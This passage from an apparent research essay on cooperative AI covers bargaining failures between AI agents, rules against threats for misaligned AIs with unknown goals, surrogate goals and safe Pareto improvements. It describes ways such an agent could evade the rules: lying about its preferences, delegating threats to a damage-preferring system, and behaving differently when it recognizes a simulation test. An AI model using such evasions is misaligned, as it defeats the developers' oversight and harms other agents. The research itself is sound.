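Goals still enter Fearon's model in two places. The first is the cost of fighting, which he measures relative to what the winner stands to gain. If A has little use for the disputed capacity, even a small cost is large relative to that gain, and A will settle easily. The second is his assumption that fighting is a cost. Suppose A enjoys fighting as much as it would enjoy having 25 more units. With even odds and costs of 10, A values the fight at 65 and B values it at 40. The total of 105 exceeds the 100 units in dispute, so no deal exists even though they agree about the odds, and even if A follows the rule perfectly and has no false beliefs.

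Goals also enter through the appetite for gambling. Fearon's result assumes that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to an equal share. This is false if A needs all 100 units. As before, a coin toss avoids this problem. Fearon cites a report that Mafia bosses avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

### Two fair rules can collide

Even if A and B know each other's goals, agree about the odds and both want to be fair, they may still disagree about what fairness requires. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of conditions also leads to a unique rule, but not the same one as Nash's. They objected to Nash's condition about removing options because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it makes his rule insensitive to how much each side gives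 up to reach a compromise. Under their rule, both sides get the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for.

If A and B both value every unit equally, the two rules both give them 50 units each. But suppose again that A's utility is the square root of the units it receives, and that disagreement payoffs are zero. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule then gives A about 38 units and B about 62, so that each gets 62 percent of its highest possible utility. Nash's rule gives A about 33 and B about 67. If A insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B insists on Nash's, they demand a total of about 105 units when only 100 are available, even though a respectable theory of fairness supports each demand.

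Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this problem in trained agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They imagine two companies that train AI negotiators separately and then deploy them without agreeing on a standard of fairness. They express each standard as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by how well both sides do. They call a clash between standards normative disagreement.

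Their simplest case is a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. In each round two players choose a concert, and if they choose differently both get nothing. The payoffs are lopsided, so three common standards recommend three different ways of coordinating:

| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Standard that favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | Largest total |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | Best result for the worse-off player |
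| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | Largest product (Nash's rule) |

In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3 and 2 in one outcome and 2 and 3 in the other, any impartial standard would select the coin toss, so normative disagreement can arise only if there is an asymmetry between the players.

Stastny and colleagues compared this game with three others. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, earn a point for any coin they pick up, and lose two points whenever the other player takes a coin of their color. Both games have one obvious way to cooperate. The third game, an asymmetric Coin Game of their own design, has cooperation coins and disagreement coins. The players can collect cooperation coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefit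 one player more than the other. A single player can take a disagreement coin. Always collecting the cooperation coins gives the largest combined payoff, but a standard that also takes equality into account lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

The experiments used two training methods. In the first, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent takes into account how its own behavior will change what the other learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent learns one policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The welfare function was either the sum of the payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. After training, some agents were paired with the partners they had trained with and others with agents trained separately.

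In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. Scores for the asymmetric Coin Game run from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best possible result by at least one of the two standards. Two separately trained tit-for-tat agents that both maximized the total scored 0.82. When one maximized the total and the other aimed for equality, the score fell to 0.12. The total-maximizing agent treated some of its partner's moves toward equality as defections and punished them.

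The collapse depended on which agent held which standard. When the standards were swapped, the mismatched pair seems to have scored 0.92, probably because an agent prepared to let its partner take extra coins has nothing to punish when the partner doesn't take them. The LOLA results for this game are also weaker evidence, because nearly all the agents LOLA produced leaned toward equality and so had little to disagree about.

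As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a list of welfare functions it accepts as standards. When its partner acts unexpectedly, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another standard. If so, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only if the partner's behavior looks like real defection. The pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the equality-minded agent was norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 when only the total-maximizing agent was. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common.

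An agent that accepts either standard will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that this weakness extends beyond their particular design. When two agents with different standards meet, and each plays a policy that is optimal under its own standard and leaves neither side a reason to deviate, neither can get more than it would under the less favorable of the two standards. A policy that reliably does better than this against many partners is no longer a best response to them, and some of them can exploit it.

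In these small experiments, the agents used lookup tables or modest neural networks and fully knew each other's rewards, and the experimenters wrote the list of standards by hand. Agents that can discuss fairness in words might settle such disagreements more easily, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate this way. But the agents' rewards were the same whichever standard they followed, so their goals don't explain the collapse to 0.12. Two developers could each give their AI a defensible rule for fair bargaining and still cause a damaging conflict between their AIs.

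### Inputs that can vary and inputs that have to match

If A and B apply the same rule to the same numbers, their demands always add up to what is available. The square-root A asks for 33 of the 100 units and B asks for 67. A different goal would change the split but not the total. A designer can therefore leave A's utilities blank in the rule and let A fill them in, and A's goal won't cause a fight unless it makes fighting attractive in itself.

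But to apply the rule, B also needs to know how A values the units. Suppose A values every unit equally and asks for 50, while B mistakes it for the square-root agent and asks for 67. Together they ask for 117 units when only 100 are available. A could tell B that it values every unit equally, but a square-root agent would say the same thing, so B has a reason to doubt it. If A is misaligned and its own developers don't know its goal, B may not know it either. Nash assumes full knowledge, so this difficulty doesn't arise in his model, but it remains even if the rule works for any goal.

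A can't infer from its desire for theorems how likely it is to win, or whether its standard of fairness should be Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This helps the case for separation, because these estimates and standards can determine whether the agents fight, and developers may be able to influence both without knowing what A wants. They could give A and B a trusted common source of evidence about their relative strength, or ensure that the standards each agent accepts overlap. Safe Pareto improvements would go further by making conflict less damaging even if the agents never agree on a standard.

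However, both measures involve B as well as A, so a developer can't carry them out by working on A alone. Developers who don't know the agents' goals also can't tell how much a shared standard is worth. For example, Nash's rule and its rival agree if both agents value every unit equally, but differ by 5 units if A's utility is the square root of the number of units it receives.

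## Whether restraint can be defined without knowing the goal

A ban on threats may be harder to write without knowing A's goal than a standard of fairness is, because the usual definition of a threat refers to what the threatener wants.

### What makes an announcement a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as an announcement that one will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the other side refuses. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls the announcement a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he has good reason to call them. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat.

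Suppose A tells B that it will take over a spare power line, which B uses for backups, unless B leaves A 65 of the 100 units. A gives up the equivalent of 5 units to take the line. If A can use the power to prove theorems, the line is worth 12 units to A. Taking it when B refuses then leaves A 7 units better off, so A's statement is a warning. If A has no use for the power, taking the line leaves A 5 units worse off, so the same statement is a threat.

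The case against a goal-free ban on threats then runs as follows:

1. The ban has to separate threats from other announcements of harm, or A could never warn anyone.
2. An announcement is a threat only if A would rather not carry it out once B has refused.
3. What A would rather do depends on its goal.
4. So the same announcement can be a threat from one agent and a warning from another.
5. So developers who don't know A's goal can't write a ban on threats that fits it.

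The last step doesn't follow, because developers who don't know A's goal may still be able to write the ban even though they can't say which of A's announcements it covers. Similarly, a bank can limit mortgage payments to a third of the borrower's income without knowing what any borrower earns.

The second step also needs to be changed, because A can alter its own preferences about carrying out the threat. Schelling describes people who stake their reputation on a threat, or who give sadists the power to punish. Whoever then decides would carry out the threat, so the announcement has, Schelling notes, in effect become a warning. A could therefore get around the ban by first giving control of the power line to a system that prefers to cause damage. To prevent this, the ban has to refer to what A would have preferred before it tried to influence B.

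The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from warnings by motive in his 1969 essay "Coercion". One of his examples is an employer who announces that the company will close if the workers elect a union. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) classifies variants of this example. An employer who would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to deter the vote is making a threat. So is an employer who doesn't care either way and makes the announcement as a deterrent, although Schelling's wording wouldn't cover this case. An employer who prefers to close and only wants to inform the workers is giving a warning. The case is harder when the employer prefers to close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. On the handout's reading, this is a warning under Nozick's view, because the wish to deter explains the announcement and not the closure. Critics could reply that an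 announcement made to change someone's behavior is already close to a threat.

### Offers, self-defense and the baseline

The standard test for telling threats from offers requires knowing the recipient's preferences and a baseline, meaning how things would normally stand without the proposal. It doesn't require knowing the speaker's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, by Scott Anderson, points out that threats and offers both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". Either a robber or a drug company could say "Your money or your life". The test compares the outcome that the recipient likes less with the baseline. A passerby who keeps her money and gets hurt is worse off than normal, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay for a vacation and doesn't get one is no worse off than normal, so the salesman is making an offer.

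Choosing the baseline is difficult. In another of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. For the same reason, he saw a threat when a drug supplier will sell an addict his usual dose only if the addict also does something disagreeable. As *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* explains, morality presumably doesn't require the supplier to sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable guide. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of a merchant who raises prices, which leaves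 customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer.

Whether self-defense counts as a threat can depend on the defender's motive or on a moral baseline. Schelling says that someone who announces that he will fight if attacked is only communicating his own incentives, and that both sides benefit if this deters the attack. But retaliation gains nothing if the attack has already destroyed everything worth defending, so a commitment to retaliate anyway is a threat by Schelling's definition, even though its purpose is defensive. A moral baseline could exempt this commitment on the ground that nobody is entitled to attack. Philosophers disagree about whether "coercion" should carry such a moral judgment. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Those who think that only illegitimate proposals coerce deny that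 this is coercion, while others count it as coercion, just like a robber's threat.

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by each side's preferences among four outcomes: nobody makes a threat (the default), the victim surrenders, the victim refuses and is punished, or the victim refuses and the extorter backs down. The extorter likes surrender best, and likes punishing less than either backing down or the default. The victim likes both surrender and punishment less than the default. The definition doesn't mention either side's goals, so it could apply equally to an AI that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips.

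However, someone has to specify the default. In Armstrong's example, the Cuban missile crisis, the default for the Americans was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, but for the Soviets it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls it "quite difficult" to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. Part of the difficulty, according to his *Factors of extortion scenarios*, is that paying someone not to carry out a threat has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since both sides prefer a deal to the worst case.

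### Rules on acts, motives and effects

Developers might try to avoid these difficulties by choosing a simpler rule. Three kinds are worth comparing:

- The act rule: never announce that you will harm another agent unless it complies.
- The motive rule: never harm another agent merely to gain compliance.
- The effects rule: never do what another agent would pay to prevent.

The act rule needs no information about A's goal, but it does need an account of what harms B and a baseline for deciding whether withholding something counts as harm. Its main weakness is that A can apply pressure without announcing anything. Schelling mentions a driver who visibly speeds up until he can't stop, so that the other driver has to yield, and a landlord who shuts off the utilities rather than threaten eviction. The rule also forbids useful warnings. If A will need the power line unless it gets 65 units, B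 would presumably like to know this before deciding.

Applying the motive rule requires knowing why A acts, and therefore how much the act is worth to A apart from its influence on B. One test is to ask what A would do if it knew that B's response was already fixed. A would still take the power line if it could use the power, but otherwise it would leave the line alone, and in that case the rule forbids taking it. Mixed motives make the rule easier to evade. Suppose two power lines are equally useful to A, but B depends on only one of them. If A picks that one to put pressure on B, it can truthfully say that it needed a power line.

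The effects rule ignores A's reasons, but it requires detailed knowledge of what B wants and of everything A's actions might lead to. Taken literally, it also forbids almost everything. B would pay to stop A from taking 50 of the disputed 100 units, so A couldn't accept even an equal share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discuss a similar result in the philosopher Michael Gorr's account, which relies heavily on the recipient's preferences. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Gorr counts the proposal as coercive. The effects rule would go further and forbid Smith to watch television. It would also give B a reason to exaggerate its dislikes, since each one would restrict A. Developers could exempt whatever A has a right to do, but they would then need a moral baseline.

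### Four hard cases

In the first three cases below, A says what it will do unless B leaves it 65 units. In the last case, A and B have already agreed on an even split, and A has said what it will do if B takes more.

- Resource: A will take over the power line, which it wants for its own work if it gets fewer than 65 units.
- Spite: A will delete B's archives. Deleting them costs A nothing, and A enjoys B's losses.
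- Service: A will stop checking B's code for errors, which it has done for free and never promised to continue.
- Punishment: A will cut B off from a shared network for a week, at some cost to itself.

| Case | Act rule | Motive rule | Effects rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Forbids the announcement, allows the taking | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Spite | Forbids the announcement, allows the deletion | Allows it | Forbids it |
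| Service | Depends on whether ending a favor is a harm | Forbids it if A stops only for leverage | Forbids it |
| Punishment | Forbids the announcement, allows the cutoff | Forbids it if its only aim is compliance | Forbids it |

Spite is the most damaging case for any rule based on the usual definition. If A is spiteful, it wants to delete the archives whether or not this gains it any capacity, so by Schelling's definition it is only giving a warning. The motive rule also permits the deletion, because A isn't doing harm *merely* to gain compliance. Schelling observes that pretending to want revenge is one way to make a threat believable, and that this is probably easiest for those who really do want it. A ban on threats, read strictly, would therefore exempt agents that enjoy fighting, even though it restrains those that dislike it.

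The motive rule makes the opposite mistake in the punishment case. A doesn't enjoy cutting B off and does it only to make B keep its word, so the rule treats this like extortion. But agreements often depend on such penalties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can safely perform first under a contract unless some power can make the other side perform afterward. Schelling similarly notes that the right to be sued is valuable to corporations because it lets them make promises that others will believe. B may want A to be able to punish it for the same reason. Developers could therefore allow any penalty that B accepted in advance, which requires a record of the agreement but no knowledge of either agent's goal. However, B may have accepted the agreement under threat, so developers may still have to identify threats made before the agreement.

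Whether the service case involves a threat depends on the baseline. A is threatening to take something away if the baseline is what B has come to expect, but proposing to sell its help if the baseline is what A owes B. The effects rule would oblige A to continue as long as B valued the service, which would give A a strong reason never to help anyone. A reasonable developer could choose either baseline, and knowing A's final goal would not settle the choice.

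The resource case also depends on a baseline, since the answer changes if B has a right to the power line. Under the motive rule, all that matters is whether A wants the line. On this reading, the rule would let A seize anything it could use, so it wouldn't restrain A at all if A's goal could use everything.

Developers could do better with a blunter rule that bans certain means and threats to use them. Anderson's own theory of coercion, described in his encyclopedia entry, centers on using or threatening force or violence to constrain or disable someone. For A, the banned means might be sabotage, deleting another agent's data and seizing equipment assigned to another agent. This rule forbids the deletion in the spite case, and it forbids taking the power line if the line belongs to B. It allows A to stop checking B's code, and it allows the network cutoff unless the cutoff disables B's systems.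 Developers could write this rule without knowing A's goal.

Such a list leaves out methods that nobody thought of, and it forbids force in self-defense unless the developers add an exception. It also misses blackmail, in which the threatened act may be innocent. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrolls in a clinical trial. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman traces the wrong of threatening to the wrong of the threatened act, which would let developers derive a ban on threats from a ban on acts. But a ban derived this way would also miss blackmail like that in Kiener's example. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, also rejects the derivation, arguing that a credible bluff is more wrongful than a false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way.

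### Letting the agent fill in its own goal

The best reply to the five-step argument is that a rule can refer to "whatever this agent wants" without its designer knowing what that is. Nash's bargaining rule already does this. Developers could similarly tell A never to do anything harmful to B that A would not do if B's response were already fixed. Under this one rule, a theorem prover that could use the power would take the power line, and a filmmaker that had no use for it would leave the line alone.

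This works best if A plans by scoring possible futures and its developers can connect the rule to those scores. The rule would compare A's score for taking the line with its score for leaving it, holding B's response fixed. In the earlier example, the difference is a gain of 7 or a loss of 5. The developers don't need to know what the scores measure, but they need to know that A acts on these scores and hasn't already made a commitment that changes them. If they can only ask A for its scores, A can falsely claim to have a use for the line.

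Developers who can't read A's evaluations may still be able to observe what A does when it can't influence B. They could put A in a simulation in which B has already made an irrevocable choice, and see whether A takes the power line anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this wouldn't reveal A's goal, but developers need to know only A's choice to apply the rule. The method fails if A doesn't believe B's choice is final, or if it recognizes the simulation and behaves differently there.

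Oesterheld and colleagues use a related idea to get language models to treat harmless threats like harmful ones without specifying what the response should be. In one method, the model rewrites the harmless threat as the corresponding harmful one, then answers the new version in a separate context without being told about the change. The designers therefore don't have to know in advance whether the model will give in. Another method trains the model to give in to both threats with the same probability. Ideally, the training would use the probabilities themselves, but most leading closed models don't make them available, and they become impractical to calculate if the model reasons at length before answering. The researchers therefore propose training on samples of the model's answers. Both methods copy the model's existing responses, which requires less access than reading its values but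 also preserves any flaws in those responses.

Filling in the goal doesn't help with the spite case. A spiteful A would accurately report that it wants to delete the archives even if B can't respond, and the rule would allow it. Developers therefore have to know at least whether A values harm for its own sake, or add a ban on particular means. They also have to supply a baseline, which A's goal doesn't contain. Armstrong thinks agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since everyone can adjust to the default once they know it. But two developers can pick different baselines, just as they can pick different standards of fairness.

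B's ignorance is harder to get around. Baumann discusses an agent that cares about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out all the details. He points out that others can't threaten a goal they can't identify, so they may go back to threatening the original one. A rule that refers to A's unstated goal leaves B in a similar position. Suppose B's policy is to give in to warnings and refuse threats. Then A has a strong reason to say it needs the power line even when it has no use for it. If B stops believing such claims, it will lose its backups whenever A is telling the truth.

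## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that developers give an agent in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal (the person it acts for) cares about. If someone then carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing. Because surrogate goals are meant to redirect threats, not prevent them, they don't depend on telling threats from warnings.

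Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general formal theory, and the Center published a research agenda on it in April 2026.

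### A threat to burn money

In Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a woman who fears death threats decides to care a great deal about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters wide. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She survives even if she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a more practical example, in which Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a local market. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob 300 dollars, and the market is worth 200 dollars to either of them. Bob's AI agent handles the dispute and gives in to such threats 60 percent of the time. If it refuses, Alice runs the advertisements. She expects to gain 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 dollars. Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 200 = 120 dollars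 from giving up the market and 0.4 × 300 = 120 dollars from the advertisements.

Bob now has his agent treat Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money exactly as it treats the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn the money instead of running the advertisements, the agent still gives in 60 percent of the time, and she still expects to gain 80 dollars. But if the agent refuses, Alice only burns her 100 dollars. Bob's expected loss from threats that Alice carries out falls from 120 dollars to 0, and Alice loses nothing by switching. Bob still expects to lose 120 dollars by giving in, because the surrogate goal doesn't make his agent any harder to extort.

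The result changes if the agent treats the two threats differently. In the table, the rate at which it gives in to the advertising threat stays at 60 percent, and only its response to the burning threat varies.

| How often the agent gives in to the burning threat | What Alice threatens | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss from giving in | Bob's expected loss from advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
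| No surrogate goal | Advertisements | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 30 percent | Advertisements | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 60 percent | Burning money | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| 80 percent | Burning money | 140 | 160 | 0 |

If the agent gives in to threats to burn money 30 percent of the time, such a threat would cost Alice 10 dollars on average, so she keeps threatening to advertise and Bob is no better off. If she switched to threatening to burn money because she wrongly expected the agent to give in 60 percent of the time, she would be the one harmed. Bob could make the agent give in to both threats only 30 percent of the time, which would make both unprofitable. But Baumann warns that threateners may punish this to discourage it, and they would aim the punishment at what Bob really cares about.

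At 80 percent, Bob loses 160 dollars in total, compared with 240 dollars without a surrogate goal. But threatening Bob has also become more profitable. Suppose a second rival, Carol, is in the same position as Alice, except that she would first have to spend 100 dollars preparing her threat. At 60 percent she wouldn't threaten Bob, because she would expect to gain only 80 dollars from it, less than the preparation costs. At 80 percent she expects to gain 140 dollars, so she threatens him too. Bob then loses 320 dollars, more than the 240 he lost without a surrogate goal. For this reason Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning they make threats neither more nor less attractive.

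If the agent treats the two threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to prefer either one and may keep threatening to advertise. Giving in to the burning threat 61 percent of the time would be enough to make her prefer it, because she would then expect to gain 83 dollars from it. The agent could also give in to the advertising threat a little less often. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that Alice might ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. Bob's agent would then be responding to her original threat in a way he may not have wanted.

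### The add-on has to match the goal's strength

The designer doesn't need to know why Bob minds the advertisements. Hardly any goal depends on whether Alice burns 100 dollars, so the same addition could protect an agent that worries about losing its archive of theorems or its paperclip factory. The addition therefore depends very little on the content of the agent's goal, as a modular add-on must.

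The strength of the surrogate goal has to change with the advertising threat. Suppose Bob's business grows until the advertisements would cost him 600 dollars, and his agent now gives in to that threat 80 percent of the time. If it still gives in to the burning threat only 60 percent of the time, Alice will go back to threatening advertisements. If advertising becomes cheaper and Alice can do the same damage for 50 dollars, the agent has to take the burning of 50 dollars as seriously as it used to take the burning of 100.

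Developers who don't know a misaligned AI's goal therefore can't decide in advance how much it should care about burned money, just as they couldn't decide how much A should dislike carrying out threats. As with a ban on threats, they could let the agent fill in the missing value, for example by telling it to treat a surrogate threat as it would treat the threat it replaces. Baumann suggests a "surrogate goal function", which would choose a suitable surrogate goal for each situation. But some part of the agent would still have to work out how the agent would have responded to the original threat.

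Baumann also requires that a surrogate goal not interfere with the agent's other goals. His platinum sphere is so rare that the agent will hardly ever use resources to prevent one. Alternatively, the surrogate goal could take effect only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to recognize threats. A single act should also not be able to threaten both the surrogate goal and the original one. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate goal for someone who fears being killed, since a death threat targets both. If Alice wants to make a bigger threat, she might threaten the original goal as well as the surrogate. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal that allows for bigger threats, such as one that makes a larger sphere worse than a small one.

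Whether a surrogate goal works can also depend on other people's goals. If Bob has partners who also dread the advertisements, a single advertising threat pressures them all. But if each partner's agent has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals pressures only one agent, so Alice may prefer her original threat. Baumann proposes that agents with similar goals adopt similar surrogate goals, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate on this, and some might do better by choosing a different one.

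### Copying responses instead of adding a goal

An agent that really hates burned money might campaign for laws against burning it or spend Bob's money on preventing it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a narrower change, concession equivalence, that avoids this. The agent learns to give in to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible threats against its original goal. It doesn't have to care about burned money in any other situation.

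The definition requires that, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an original threat that would cost the threatener *r* times as much to carry out. If *r* is 1, threatening to burn 100 dollars works as well as threatening to spend 100 dollars on advertisements. If *r* is 1.25, threatening to burn 80 dollars is enough. Alice then expects to gain 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 80 = 88 dollars from the burning threat and 80 dollars from the advertising threat, so she has a reason to switch. DiGiovanni suggests that a ratio above 1 could compensate threateners for the risk that the agent won't give in as promised.

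Concession equivalence is closer to a modular add-on than a surrogate goal is, because it changes only how the agent responds to threats, whereas a surrogate goal adds at least a little to what the agent wants. It copies the agent's original responses, so it automatically matches the strength of the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a policy of this kind. But Alice may find such a policy harder to believe than a surrogate goal, since the agent would have to give up things it values to avoid an outcome it doesn't mind.

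### What makes an improvement safe

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. Each commission can raise an army and demand the desert, or raise an army only to defend its present borders. If both demand the desert, they fight a war. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff:

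| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions could also do without armies. Neither would choose this by default, because a country with an army could invade one without. But the parliaments can agree to forbid armies and tell both commissions to treat an unarmed clash, which is actually worth 1 to each country, as though it were a war worth −3. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one.

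In Oesterheld and Conitzer's notation, Γ is the original game and Γˢ is the game that the commissions play under the new instructions. Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ) are the outcomes they reach, and **u** lists the countries' true payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every party. The certainty rests on two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an option that is worse for them than some other option whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda uses a broader definition that also covers other kinds of agreement. There, an SPI is a change *f* to the agents' strategies such that, for every combination of strategies *p* in some set, every agent does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*.

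Neither parliament needs to predict what its commission will do, because whether Aliceland expects to get the desert, to back down or to fight, it does at least as well with the new instructions. Other agreements usually require such a prediction. For example, if Bob wanted to pay Alice to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she could otherwise get from him.

The parliaments don't need to agree on a fair division either. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve, and they crash if both dare. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will agree to toss a coin over who gets to dare. But both can accept a change that leaves them at least as well off no matter whose expectation is right.

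In the desert example, each commission has to act on a payoff that its parliament knows to be false. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave the players' goals alone and change the real consequences. In their version of Chicken, a player who dares against one who swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. The players agree to play a symbolic version first, for example by writing "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and bind themselves to carry out an action and a payment for each result. These commitments move every payoff halfway toward 5:

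| Result | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |

The payments come from an option that neither player would normally choose. If Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves in the game on paper, Player 2 makes a larger concession in the real game. That concession is worth 8 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2, and Player 1 then pays 3 back to Player 2.

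Every payoff has to move in proportion so that each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If only the crash became less bad, daring would become more attractive. This requirement can rule out any improvement. Suppose two players can burn money but can't pay each other, and they might reach either of two different outcomes where neither player can gain without hurting the other. An SPI must leave both outcomes as they are. But a proportional change that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so nothing can improve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable in randomly generated games. They also show that SPIs exist in almost any game that isn't purely a fight over a fixed total, if the players can make side contracts with an outsider.

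Most of these arrangements need both sides to take part, but some need only one. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it, which leaves both worse off. If Robot 1's owner binds it not to steal, Robot 2 can stop guarding. The owner also has to adjust Robot 1's payoffs so that the robots still choose between two projects as they did before. Only Robot 1's owner has to change anything, just as Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal without Alice's help.

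### What Alice knows and what she believes

Alice may know more about her own costs than Bob's developers do. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* considers this one of two main obstacles. Suppose Alice owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for 70 dollars. The advertising threat is then worth 92 dollars to her, so she won't switch to a burning threat worth 80. Bob's agent could get her to switch by giving in to the burning threat 65 percent of the time, which would make it worth 95 dollars. This would cost Bob another 10 dollars in expected concessions and save him 120 dollars in expected damage.

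But his developers don't know what Alice pays for advertising. If it is 40 dollars, 65 percent isn't enough to make her switch, and if it is the full 100 dollars, they have conceded more than they needed to. Baumann accepts that improving Bob's chance of deflecting threats weakens his bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models such cases, in which the threatener's hidden losses can include damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. The objection doesn't refute the idea, but it does mean that protection usually comes with a weaker bargaining position.

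The other obstacle is credibility. People learn what an agent wants largely by watching what it does. Alice can see Bob's agent working to protect his business, but a well-designed surrogate goal never affects the agent's behavior unless someone makes a threat, so she has plenty of evidence for the original goal and none for the surrogate. The agent could demonstrate the surrogate goal by spending money to prevent money from being burned, but then the surrogate goal would interfere with the original one.

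Baumann replies that developers could make an AI's goals transparent, so that Alice wouldn't have to infer them from its behavior. In his 2017 post he suggests that Alice might run a faithful simulation of the agent, or that developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. He also argues that failing to convince Alice wouldn't make things worse, because she would threaten the original goal and the agent would respond as it would have without the surrogate goal. This holds only if adding the surrogate goal doesn't change how the agent responds to the original threat.

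### If conflict costs less, why not demand more?

The parliaments in the desert example know that their agreement has made a clash harmless, even if their commissions act as though it hadn't. This gives each parliament a reason to appoint a commission that always demands the desert. Such a commission gets 1 against a rival that also demands it, where refraining would get 0, and 2 against a rival that refrains, where refraining would get 1. So both parliaments appoint such commissions, and each country gets 1. If Bobbesia would otherwise have backed down, Aliceland would have got 2, so the possibility of an SPI has left Aliceland worse off. These commissions may also start a real war with a third country that hasn't joined the agreement.

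Vojta Kovarik, whom DiGiovanni cites, makes this his main objection. The theory works as intended only if people choose and train their agents as though SPIs didn't exist, and they may unintentionally fail to do so. If companies notice that their tougher negotiators get better results, they may keep those and drop the others, even if nobody connects the results to conflict being less harmful.

DiGiovanni accepts that agents will have this incentive and that others will refuse to take part unless something removes it. The agenda considers two conditions that an agent's demands might have to meet:

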